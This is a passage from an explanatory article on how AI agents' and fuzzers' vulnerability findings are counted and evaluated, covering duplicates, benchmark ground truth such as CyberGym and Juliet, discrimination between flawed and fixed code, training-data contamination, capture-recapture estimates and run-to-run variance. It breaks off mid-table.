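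VulnCheck is right that other people sometimes find a flaw before Anthropic does. Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck notes another case, in which the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. But Anthropic doesn't mark such cases as duplicates in the ledger. It may withdraw the entry, or keep it and record on the finding's page that the flaw was already known.

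An agent's repeat of its own finding and its rediscovery of somebody else's have different effects on a count.

| Quantity | Repeat of the agent's own finding | Flaw that somebody else found first |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities the agent found | Subtract it | Keep it |
| Vulnerabilities the agent found first | Subtract it | Subtract it |
| Reports maintainers had to read | Keep it | Keep it |

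An independent rediscovery is evidence of what the agent can do, even though it tells defenders nothing new. A repeat adds nothing to the evidence or to what defenders know, and it can distort precision. Suppose an agent makes 100 findings, of which 90 are real but describe only 30 vulnerabilities, while the ten false ones are all different. Its precision is 90% if the evaluator counts findings, but 75% (30 out of 40) after merging repeats. Anthropic's 94.2% is a share of findings, so the share after merging could be higher or lower.

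The duplicate rate depends on the denominator. VulnCheck divides the duplicates by all 37,966 candidates and gets 4.4%. But Anthropic can mark a finding as a duplicate only if it is in the ledger, and duplicates make up about 23% of the ledger's 7,349 entries. If Anthropic had reported all of the duplicates, maintainers would have received about 6,750 reports for the 5,087 vulnerabilities Anthropic now counts.

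The opposite mistake, counting two vulnerabilities as one, seems to be rarer. One of Anthropic's findings in the FreeBSD operating system has two CVEs, and its title lists two faults, one in the terminal code and one in the memory-management code. If the faults need separate fixes, the finding is two vulnerabilities.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many duplicates remain among the candidates. The glossary defines candidates as "distinct" crashes or hypotheses, without explaining how Anthropic decides that two are distinct. If 23% of them were repeats, as in the ledger, the 37,966 candidates would describe about 29,000 different suspected flaws.

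## Test sets with known answers

Anthropic's dashboard can't show how many vulnerabilities its agents missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in live software. Without that number, researchers can't calculate recall, the share of existing flaws that a tool finds. They can estimate it by comparing separate searches of the same code, but they usually measure it by running the tool on a test set, a collection of code whose flaws they already know. The list of those flaws is called the ground truth.

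Good test sets are hard to make. NIST held six exercises for static analysers between 2008 and 2023, and kept adding new kinds of test code because each kind had a serious weakness. People who design tests for AI agents have since run into most of the same weaknesses.

### Realistic, plentiful and fully labelled

Cohen, Cupif and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions*, give three criteria for an ideal test set:

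- The code is realistic, meaning that it is as complex as the software people actually use.
- It contains many flaws of many types, so that a tool's score doesn't depend on luck with a handful of them.
- The evaluator knows where every flaw is.

NIST had no test code that met all three criteria. In its fifth exercise, it used three kinds of code that each met two. The first was the production code of Asterisk, a telephone system with over 500,000 lines, and Wireshark, a network analyser with more than two million. For the second, NIST looked only at flaws in the same two programs for which CVEs already existed, and also ran the tools on later versions in which developers had fixed those flaws. The third consisted of small synthetic programs.

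| | Production code | Programs with known CVEs | Synthetic programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plentiful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fully labelled | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can measure recall | No | For a few flaws | Yes |
| Can measure precision | Yes, if people check warnings | No | Yes |

The labels for the programs with known CVEs cover only the vulnerabilities that somebody had reported, so these programs are not fully labelled. A warning about some other part of Wireshark might be a false alarm or a new discovery, and there is no way to tell which from the list of CVEs.

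The synthetic programs came from the Juliet test suite, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) created. Its first version had about 60,000 test cases covering 177 types of weakness. *Evaluating Bug Finders* (Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, 2015) explains that experts build such a suite by writing short templates that contain a flaw, which a computer then combines with different code structures. One program might use a dangerous value directly, while another passes the same value through a loop or a second file. Each flawed program has a corrected version.

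On average, the analysers in that study found about 20% of the flaws in the plainest Java programs but about 16% when the program had an extra branch, loop or similar structure, and real software has many such structures at once.

The tools' precision was also generally higher on the synthetic Java programs than on the real chat server Openfire and wiki software JSPWiki. Three of the four tools reached about 90% on the synthetic code. No standard correction would turn a synthetic score into a real one, since the tools also did better on Openfire than on JSPWiki. In the C and C++ tests, recall was usually higher on Juliet than on known CVEs, but one tool had higher recall on the CVEs. AI filters have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored near the top on the OWASP Benchmark but poorly on real projects.

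### Planting bugs in real programs

An evaluator could in principle meet all three criteria by adding many known bugs to a real program. LAVA, a system from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, does this automatically. It runs the program and follows the input data through it to find places that could hold a bug and input data that could trigger it. It then changes the code to create the bug. The evaluator knows where each bug is and which input triggers it, and LAVA can add thousands in minutes.

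Cohen and colleagues objected that LAVA alters the way data flows through the program and can create only a few types of bug, all related to buffer overflows. Another system, EvilCoder, looks for code protected by a security check and then breaks or removes the check. The resulting bug is closer to a mistake a programmer might make, such as the missing check behind Heartbleed. But EvilCoder doesn't produce an input that triggers the bug, so the evaluator can't easily confirm that the bug is real.

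NIST injected bugs on a large scale in its sixth exercise, which Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) describe in *SATE VI Report*. The organisers collected existing bugs from bug trackers and a public vulnerability database, and injected others with automated tools and by hand. Wireshark contained both kinds, so the organisers could compare a tool's results on each within one program. In every test case, the tools found injected bugs at a different rate from existing ones. The organisers concluded that they needed better injected bugs.

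This result means that recall on injected bugs is a poor estimate of recall on real ones, even when the surrounding code is identical. It may also rank tools wrongly, since there is no reason to expect injection to help or hurt them all equally. A tool that recognises the pattern of the injected code will gain more than one that doesn't.

Another reason fuzzing researchers distrusted injected bugs is that, if everyone tests on the same ones, developers can tune their fuzzers to find them without getting any better at finding real bugs. Magma, a test set for fuzzers, therefore uses real bugs. Its developers took bugs that had already been fixed, put them back into newer versions of the programs and added code that records when an input triggers each one. An evaluator can then count bugs directly instead of grouping crashes. The size of the set is limited because somebody has to put each bug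 back, and it can include only bugs that somebody has already found.

For the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the organisers planted vulnerabilities in real open-source programs. The competing systems found some of these, and also some that nobody had planted. A system's recall on the planted vulnerabilities is the share of them it found. The other discoveries are good evidence that the systems can find real flaws, but recall can't be calculated for those flaws because nobody knows how many the programs contained.

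### Telling flawed code from fixed code

An analyser that flagged every call to `memcpy` would have found Heartbleed, but it would also have kept reporting it after the fix. A test that contains only the flawed version can't distinguish such a tool from a good one.

Adding the fixed versions helps, but precision alone still overstates how well a tool works. Suppose a test set has 100 flawed programs and the fixed version of each. A tool that flags every program finds all 100 flaws, so its recall is 100%. It also makes 100 false reports, so its precision is 50%. On real code, where flaws are rare, the same tool's precision would fall to the base rate.

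The NSA's studies of static analysers used a measure called discrimination to deal with this. A tool gets credit for a pair of programs only if it flags the flawed version and does not flag the fixed one. The tool that flags everything therefore has a discrimination of zero.

In NIST's fifth exercise, eight C and C++ analysers had similar precision on the Juliet programs but very different discrimination. These are the results for four of them:

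| Tool | Share of weakness types it detected | Recall on those types | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9% | 56% | 93% |
| B | 42% | 25% | 86% |
| A | 29% | 21% | 74% |
| G | 35% | 2% | 45% |

The discrimination figures appear to be shares of the flaws that each tool found, since tool G could not have discriminated 45% of all flaws while finding so few. Calculated this way, discrimination can be high for a tool that rarely reports anything. Suppose a tool flags programs at random, each with probability q. It finds a share q of the flaws, and for a share 1 − q of those it does not flag the fixed version. If it flags only 2% of programs, its discrimination is 98%.

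Dividing by all the flaws in the test set avoids this. The random tool then scores q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. A tool that scores well above 25% on a large set must be reacting to the difference between flawed and fixed code.

Tool G did badly by either calculation. When it flagged a flawed program, it usually also flagged the fixed version, which suggests that it was reacting to features that both versions shared.

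Researchers have applied this idea to language models. PrimeVul, a data set of vulnerable functions, pairs some of them with their repaired versions. A model gets a pair right only if it labels both functions correctly.

In April 2026, AISLE ran a small test using a 17-year-old FreeBSD vulnerability that Anthropic had just publicised. Mythos Preview had found the flaw, a missing length check that let a remote attacker overflow a block of memory. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, gave the vulnerable function to eight smaller or cheaper models, and all eight found the flaw. He argued that the system around the model matters more than the model itself. AISLE builds such systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

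A reader then pointed out that one of these models still reported a vulnerability after the repair. Fort retested both versions, running six models three times on each.

| Model | Flagged the flawed version | Flagged the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
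| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Together, the models flagged the flawed version all 18 times and the fixed version 12 times out of 18. Recall was 100%, precision 60% (18 of 30 flags) and discrimination 33% (6 of 18). On this function, three of the six models did no better than a tool that flags everything. Their most common argument against the fixed code was that an attacker could bypass the new check with a negative length, which is impossible because FreeBSD stores the length as a number that can't be negative.

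These percentages come from one function, and three runs of the same model are not independent tests. The fixed version is also unusually hard to judge because it differs from a real vulnerability by a single check, so the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary functions. On the other hand, Fort's prompts contained hints about where the danger was, and he acknowledges that the models would do no better, and possibly worse, in a fully autonomous scan. A commenter on the forum post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that the models had to judge only a single piece of code, whereas the real task is to find a vulnerability among a large amount of harmless code.

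AISLE partly answered this objection in *System Over Model*, which reports that its scanner repeatedly detected the same vulnerability without anyone selecting the code by hand, using models as small as GPT-OSS-20b. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent blogger clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two small models, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B. They at first seemed to miss the vulnerability, but a rerun found it. The larger problem was that the scanner passed on so many false positives that the real finding was hard to pick out. Fort's test on the fixed function had pointed to this problem, which the test on the flawed version alone could not have revealed.

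### CyberGym and the patched program

CyberGym is the largest of these tests for AI agents, and developers of several leading models have reported scores on it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *CyberGym* from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. It is also realistic, since the median project has about 387,000 lines of code. Labelling the vulnerabilities took little work because they come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. OSS-Fuzz keeps an input that triggers each fault, and a search through the project's changes finds the one that stopped the fault.

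In the main version of the test, each task has four steps:

1. The agent receives the source code from just before the fix and a short description of the vulnerability.
2. It writes an input meant to trigger the vulnerability.
3. It can try inputs on the old program as often as it likes within its limits, and sees whether the program crashes.
4. The evaluator runs the input on the old program and on the patched one. The agent passes if the input crashes the old program and doesn't crash the patched one.

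Both programs include memory-error detectors. The patched program serves the same purpose as the fixed program in a Juliet pair. An input that crashes both programs has probably triggered something other than the vulnerability the developers fixed.

Scores have risen quickly, and a test that was very hard in 2025 is now close to solved. The best result in the original study was 22.0%, for GPT-5 on a subset of 300 tasks. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, November 2026) reported 85.3% for GLM-5.3 on the full set. The two studies used different harnesses and limits, so the model alone may not account for the whole gain.

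CyberGym gives the agent a description of each vulnerability, so its scores don't measure recall in a search for unknown ones. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the vulnerabilities with the description and 3.5% without it. The set also leaves out every kind of flaw that a fuzzer with a memory-error detector can't catch, so an agent's score is weak evidence of its ability to find a flaw like Rocket.Chat's broken password check.

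### Wrong labels and wrong targets

Ding and Wu checked whether the materials for each CyberGym task agree with one another. They used the original crash report to define the intended bug and found inconsistencies in 338 of the 1,507 tasks, or 22.4%.

In 205 tasks, the patched program still contained a bug that fitted the description. One of these tasks involved rawspeed, a library for reading photographs. Its developers added a missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but overlooked the code for green pixels, which they fixed later. GLM-5.3's input crashed the unpatched program at the right place, but it also crashed the patched program, apparently in the green-pixel code, so the agent failed the task.

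In another 110 tasks, the description and the patch were both for a different bug than the one in the crash report. An agent that correctly follows such a description may trigger the wrong bug. The remaining 23 tasks had an error in only the description or only the patch.

Ding and Wu also checked which bug GLM-5.3 had triggered in each task.

| Result of GLM-5.3's final input | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
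| Passed by triggering the intended bug | 1,187 | 78.8% |
| Passed by triggering another bug | 89 | 5.9% |
| Passed, but the crash report was inadequate | 10 | 0.7% |
| Failed because both versions crashed | 149 | 9.9% |
| Failed because the old version didn't crash | 72 | 4.8% |

An input can pass by triggering the wrong bug, because the patched version may fix more than the intended one. In a task on HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text in fonts, the intended bug was in the code for one kind of font table. GLM-5.3's input contained no such table. It triggered a bug in the code for a different font format, and passed because the patched version also fixed that bug.

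If only the intended bug counts, the score falls from 85.3% to 78.8%. But of the 149 inputs the test rejected because they crashed both versions, 20 appeared to trigger the intended bug in the old version. Counting those as passes raises the score to 80.1%.

Leaving out the inconsistent tasks matters more. On the 1,169 tasks with no inconsistency, GLM-5.3 triggered the intended bug and passed 86.3% of the time, slightly above its score on the full set. So the errors that helped the model and those that hurt it roughly cancelled out, unless the inconsistent tasks were also harder for other reasons. They might not cancel out for a model with a different mix of errors.

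The audit's own labels could be wrong. A language model assigned most of them, in two separate rounds, and experts settled the 107 disagreements. A blind review changed two labels among 90 tasks on which the rounds had agreed. Apart from a few exceptional cases, no person independently checked the verdicts on which bug each input triggered. More than half of those verdicts came from comparing the type of crash and the top three entries of the call stack, a method that can count different bugs as one.

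*CyberBinGym* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents work on compiled programs without the source code, has a stricter check. An input must make the memory-error detector report the expected error in the unpatched program, and must not make the patched program fail. This should reject many inputs that trigger the wrong bug, although two bugs can still produce the same kind of error.

### Real discoveries scored as failures

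CyberGym's own evaluation produced 759 inputs that crashed the patched programs, all of which the scoring rule treats as failures. Wang and colleagues found that 35 of them also crashed the latest version of the software. These led to nine previously unreported vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. Other crashes exposed 18 patches that had not fully fixed the original vulnerability, and Wang and colleagues replaced the patched versions in those tasks. Ding and Wu later found many more incomplete patches, mostly by reading the code, which can reveal gaps that no agent's input had triggered.

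An evaluator who compares an agent's prose findings with a list can also count real vulnerabilities as false positives. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three deliberately vulnerable web applications. Security researchers had listed 108 vulnerabilities in them, and a language model matched the agents' findings to the list. A finding without a match counted as a false positive, even if it described a real vulnerability missing from the list.

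Suppose a list has 60 vulnerabilities and an agent reports 50 distinct findings. Thirty match the list, ten are real but unlisted, and ten are false. The evaluator would calculate a precision of 60% and a recall of 50%. If experts reviewed the unmatched findings and added the ten real ones to the list, precision would rise to 80% and recall to 57% (40 out of 70).

Conde and colleagues recommend repeating this sort of review at regular intervals and then rescoring. Every agent has to be rescored, because new vulnerabilities can change an agent's recall even when its findings stay the same. If only a rival had found the ten new vulnerabilities, the first agent's recall would fall from 50% to 43%. Measured recall may still be too high after a review, which can't add vulnerabilities that no person or agent has noticed.

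XBOW wrote one of the applications used by Conde and colleagues as a challenge that an agent passes by retrieving a single planted secret. The researchers listed 20 vulnerabilities in it, including some that its creators had not intended. Even agents that reported few findings had many false positives there. Conde and colleagues treat this as evidence that the application is a hard test of precision. It could also mean that the list of 20 is less complete than the lists for the other applications, although the researchers had revised it over several rounds.

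### Sets that contain only vulnerable code

Some test sets can't produce a false positive. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, asked four models whether functions from real projects were vulnerable. Every function in the test was vulnerable, so every "yes" was correct and precision had to be 100%.

This inflates F1, the score that combines precision and recall. When precision is fixed at 100%, F1 is 2r / (1 + r), where r is recall, so a model that finds half of the vulnerabilities gets 0.67. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.993 on functions shown without their surrounding code, but a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 1.

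The lack of safe functions also affects the study's main conclusion. Lira and colleagues tested whether models do better when they also see the functions that call the target function or the ones it calls. On 237 functions, GPT-4.1 Mini's recall fell from 74% to 54% when it was shown the functions that the target calls. The extra code may have confused the model, as the researchers suggest, or it may have made the model more cautious about flagging code, which would also mean fewer false alarms on safe functions. Without safe functions, the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

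Lira and colleagues state that the test can't measure false positives. They also had a person grade a sample of the models' explanations, which helps catch models that simply say "yes". Claude Haiku 4.5 got full marks for 93.6% of the functions in the sample, for naming the type, location and cause of the vulnerability and explaining how to exploit or fix it. But a model can explain real vulnerabilities well and still invent others in safe code, as most of the models in AISLE's test did.

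Tests based on a company's past incidents have the same limitation. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes a test set built from vulnerabilities that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed. All 89 cases are vulnerable. In 40 cases, the agent reviews the code change that introduced the vulnerability, and in the other 49 it searches the company's code as it was just before the fix.

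| Model | Found when reviewing the change | Found when searching the code before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri present these figures only as measures of recall. In the searches where Sonnet 4.6 missed the known vulnerability, it reported five other findings on average. In one case, it missed a vulnerability that exposed private messages but reported missing access checks in related parts of the same service. Those findings may well have been real, but the test could not score them.

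A test of recall alone also penalises caution. The agents reviewing changes were instructed to miss a theoretical problem rather than report noise. Obeying would lower an agent's recall, and its score would not reflect the false alarms it avoided. This could explain part of the gap between the two columns. The search may also have been easier because the agents started from a list of modified files, apparently those the fix would change.

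Airbnb's set is realistic and has reliable labels, but it is small, like NIST's set of known CVEs. Sonnet 4.6's lead over GPT-5.5 in the second column could easily be due to chance. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 in the first column was statistically significant.

Airbnb could measure how well agents distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code without collecting new incidents. It already has the code from just after each fix, and the researchers used a language model to check that the known vulnerability was gone. They could run the same agents on the 49 fixed versions and count how often an agent still reports the old vulnerability. This would not measure overall precision, because the fixed code may contain other flaws, but it would identify an agent that flags suspicious-looking code whether or not it is safe.

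### Answers in the training data

A model's training data may include the answers to a test based on public vulnerabilities, because fixes, advisories and discussions of old flaws are on the web and developers train models on much of it. A model that has memorised a fix can identify the vulnerability without the skill the test is supposed to measure.

Wang and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing vulnerabilities that became public before and after each model's training data ended.

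| Model | Success on earlier vulnerabilities | Success on later vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the later vulnerabilities. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect on these models, but it can't rule out a smaller one, because each comparison depends on at most 11 successes in the later group. GPT-4.1's success rate, for example, fell by more than 40%, yet chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten.

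The comparison also cannot be made for models whose training data runs past April 2025, when CyberGym's newest vulnerability became public. GLM-5.3 is probably one of these models. Ding and Wu disabled its web search during the test so that it could not look up the fixes, but it may already have learned some of them in training.

Models can score badly on tests they saw in training. Fort gave more than 25 models a short program from the OWASP Benchmark that looks open to SQL injection but is safe, because it discards the user's input before building the database query. He thinks the benchmark was almost certainly in the training data of large models, but many of the models he tested called the program vulnerable, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all three versions of GPT-4.1. Opus 4.6 later got it right.

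Models are unlikely to have seen private incidents such as Airbnb's in training, because the code and reports are not on the public web. However, outsiders can't check the labels or rerun the test. Maintainers of a public test have to keep adding vulnerabilities that are too new to be in the training data, and each one needs a correct description, a complete patch and someone to check both.

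## Missed vulnerabilities, repeated runs and search effort

A count of findings from live software doesn't show whether the search found most of the vulnerabilities or only a few. Evaluators can estimate how many remain by having two searchers examine the same code and comparing their results.

### Estimating the total from two searches

Biologists use this method, which they call capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose searcher A finds 60 vulnerabilities in a program. Searcher B, working independently, finds 50, and 15 of those are also on A's list. A therefore found 30% of B's vulnerabilities. If B's are typical of all the vulnerabilities in the program, A found about 30% of the total, which must be around 200:

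total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (60 × 50) / 15 = 200

The searchers found 95 different vulnerabilities between them, so about 105 remain. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, credit the security expert Dan Geer with bringing the method to software about ten years ago.

The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap. Even if the program has 200 vulnerabilities, chance would make the overlap 10 or fewer, or 20 or more, roughly one time in ten. An overlap of 10 would give an estimate of 300, and an overlap of 20 would give 150.

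A worse error arises when both searchers tend to look in the same places. Suppose the program really has 300 vulnerabilities, 100 easy to find and 200 hard.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Found by A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Found by B | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Expected overlap | 13.5 | 1.5 | 15 |

The formula still gives 200, which is 100 too low, because the easy vulnerabilities make up most of both lists. Flaws that neither searcher can find don't affect the estimate. Two fuzzers with the same memory-error detector could find nearly the same bugs and both miss a flaw like Rocket.Chat's broken password check.

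Two runs of the same AI model are especially likely to have this problem. When Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each model twice on Conduit, between 35% and 83% of the flaws found in either run were found in both. At 83%, the capture-recapture estimate would be that a single run finds about 91% of all the flaws. Yet the average run in the study found about 70 flaws, roughly a quarter of the 265 that all 48 runs found together. Close agreement between two runs of one model is therefore weak evidence that few flaws remain.

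False positives make the estimate too high, because two searchers rarely report the same false flaw. Suppose a fifth of each searcher's findings are false and none of the false ones match. A then has 48 real findings and B has 40, still with 15 in common, so the correct estimate is 128. Including the false findings raises it to 200. The effect is smaller if models make the same mistake, as when several wrongly reported that a negative length could defeat FreeBSD's fix. Missed duplicates also raise the estimate, because they reduce the counted overlap.

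The best comparison therefore uses only confirmed findings from searchers that differ as much as possible, such as a fuzzer and an AI agent. Even then, the result is more likely to be too low than too high, because some flaws are hard for any searcher to find.

Aggarwal and Singh also describe a version in which developers fix everything from one search before a second, equally thorough one. If the searches find 80 and then 60 vulnerabilities, the catch has fallen by a quarter. Each search must therefore find about a quarter of what is there, which puts the original total at 320:

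total = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂) = 80² / (80 − 60) = 320

They then imagine an AI system that makes 800 findings in one search and 720 in the next, which gives an estimated total of 8,000, and argue that vulnerabilities in real software are dense. They work for HackerOne, which sells vulnerability management. Their example doesn't separate real findings from false ones. If 400 of the findings in each search were false, the real ones would number 400 and 320, and the estimate would drop to 2,000.

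The formula also fails if an agent stops after finding a few flaws. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested older open-weight models on files with known numbers of vulnerabilities. On C files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities when each file had one, but only 39% when each had nine. An agent that always reported four flaws per file might find as many in the second search as in the first, which would make the formula divide by zero.

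### Discoveries seen only once

While breaking German naval codes, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed another way to estimate what remains undiscovered, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Their method estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied it to fuzzing by comparing a fuzzer to an ecologist collecting insects in a forest. Each input is a specimen, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, is a species.

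The Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next sample is new ≈ things seen exactly once / samples taken

Suppose an agent's 200 confirmed findings describe 80 different vulnerabilities, 30 of which appear only once. The chance that the next confirmed finding describes a new vulnerability is about 30/200, or 15%. Dividing by the 80 vulnerabilities instead would wrongly give 38%.

This works because any one of the 200 findings would be new to someone who had the other 199 only if none of those described the same vulnerability. That is true of exactly 30 findings.

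A related formula, called Chao1, estimates the total from the number of things seen once (f₁) and twice (f₂):

total ≈ different things seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

If 15 of the vulnerabilities in the example appear exactly twice, the estimate is 80 + 900/30, or 110, so about 30 vulnerabilities would remain unfound.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. These are the results after 12 and 24 hours:

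| | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated total paths | about 6,400 | about 5,200 |

By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths and had almost stopped finding new ones, so the 12-hour estimate was nearly a fifth too high and the 24-hour estimate was slightly too low. Both estimates are useful as rough guides but are not precise enough to report to three significant figures.

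AFL found no crashes in that week. Böhme argues that the estimate is still informative, because an input that reveals a new vulnerability must also do something new. The chance that the next input takes a new path is thus an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a vulnerability the detector can recognise. The limit applies only to inputs this fuzzer can generate from its starting files, so it is weak evidence of what an attacker with a different tool would find. The probabilities also shift when a fuzzer uses earlier results to choose its next inputs, and *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* explains that the risk of a remaining bug can't be estimated directly for such fuzzers.

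An evaluator who applies Good-Turing to whole agent runs has to allow for runs that produce many findings. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a single test run that reaches 23 parts of a program. Each part has been seen in exactly one run, so the formula divides 23 by 1 and gives 23, which is impossible for a probability. The remedy is to count the runs that contain at least one discovery seen in no other run, and divide by the total number of runs.

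For example, if four of an agent's ten runs each found something that no other run did, the chance that an eleventh run will find something new is about 40%. The estimate is the same whether those four runs found four unique vulnerabilities or 30. On eight benchmark programs for fuzzers, this correction reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size.

### Identical runs, different results

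A fuzzer changes its inputs at random, so two runs with the same settings can give very different results. Klees and colleagues ran AFL and its variant AFLFast about 30 times each on five programs, for 24 hours per run. They counted AFL's "unique" crashes, which greatly overstate the number of bugs but still show how much runs can vary.

On nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program, AFL found a median of 448 crashes and AFLFast a median of 1,239. But one AFL run found just over 1,200 and one AFLFast run found only about 800, so a comparison of those two runs would have wrongly favoured AFL. On the video program FFmpeg, the best AFL run found 550 crashes and the worst AFLFast run found 150, although their medians were nearly equal.

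The length of the run can also reverse a result. When both fuzzers started from three sample files for nm, AFLFast was ahead after six hours, with a median of four crashes against none for AFL. After 24 hours, AFL had 14 and AFLFast had eight. Both differences were statistically significant, so a significance test at six hours would have supported the opposite conclusion from one at 24 hours.

The choice of starting file mattered even more. AFLFast's large lead on nm came from runs that started with an empty file. When runs started with one small valid program instead, the medians were 23 for AFL and 24 for AFLFast. The nearest equivalents for an AI agent are its prompt and the code it sees first, so a comparison of two agents should try several of each.

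Many researchers did not follow this advice. Of the 150 fuzzing papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. Applying a test to too few runs was also common. Researchers often choose the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the results of all runs of two tools and calculates how likely such a ranking would be if the tools were equally good.

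With three runs per tool, this test can never show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. There are 20 ways to arrange three results from one tool and three from the other. In two of them, every run of one tool beats every run of the other, so even a perfect separation has a 10% probability of arising by chance. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs.

### One hundred runs of o3

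Language models also choose their output partly at random. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) measured how much this matters for a vulnerability he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. During login, ksmbd could release the memory holding a user's details and then continue to use it.

Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of code and no tools, told it to look for this type of flaw, and asked it to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm. He repeated the request 100 times.

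| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Found the vulnerability | 8 |
| Reported no bug | 66 |
| Reported a false alarm | 28 |

The published figures add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the vulnerability in three of its 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but two equally good models would differ by this much by chance about one time in five.

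At a hit rate of 8%, a user would need 28 runs for a 90% chance of finding the vulnerability, and would have to read about eight false alarms. When Heelan then supplied about 12,000 lines, including the code for every command that ksmbd accepts, o3 found the vulnerability only once in 100 runs. At that rate, a 90% chance would take about 230 runs. A report that listed only the vulnerabilities o3 had found would look the same in both cases.

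In the larger test, some of the output also described a similar flaw in the code for logging off, which Heelan had not known about and which became CVE-2025-37899. He estimated that the test produced about 50 useless reports for each useful one. In reply to a reader, he compared using a language model to fuzzing, since both draw samples from a distribution. He argued that it doesn't matter if 99% of the results are nonsense when there is a reliable way to check them.

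Newer models have far surpassed o3. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that agents were discovering, validating and patching real vulnerabilities without human help before the restricted frontier models of 2026, and that open-weight models later matched them in discovery and validation. Heelan's hit rates are therefore out of date, but repeated runs still gave different results in 2026.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, report the results of running the same AI scan ten times on Pillow, a Python library for handling images. Each scan produced a similar number of findings, between 125 and 147, but only 56 findings appeared in all ten. Together the scans produced 243 different findings, so a single scan found between 51% and 60% of the combined total. Wu and colleagues estimate that unlimited scans would find 302.

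Nobody had confirmed these findings. In the same study's scans of 14 programs, running the code produced evidence for only 644 of 2,933 findings (22%). The rest may still be real, since some programs are hard to set up for testing. But if many of the Pillow findings are false alarms that rarely repeat across runs, 302 overestimates the number of real vulnerabilities the scanner could find.

The two runs per model on Conduit are better evidence in that they count only validated flaws. Depending on the model, an average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the model found in its two runs combined. Some studies now repeat runs routinely. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), for instance, ran each task three times to check consistency.

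### The cost of the next vulnerability

Two counts are hard to compare if one search had a much larger budget. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how results grow with computing power, using more than four years of processor time to fuzz nearly 300 programs. Finding the same vulnerabilities in half the time takes twice as many machines. But finding more vulnerabilities in the same time takes far more machines, because each additional vulnerability multiplies the number needed.

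The reason is that some bugs are much rarer than others. If one input in a thousand triggers a bug, a fuzzer will probably find it within a few thousand inputs. A bug that one input in a million triggers takes about a thousand times as long. When rarity varies this widely, each doubling of the inputs brings roughly the same number of new bugs within reach:

vulnerabilities found ≈ a + b × log₂(machines)

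Here a is the number found with one machine and b is the number that each doubling adds. Suppose a is 40 and b is 5.

| Machines | Vulnerabilities found | Machines per extra vulnerability in the last doubling |
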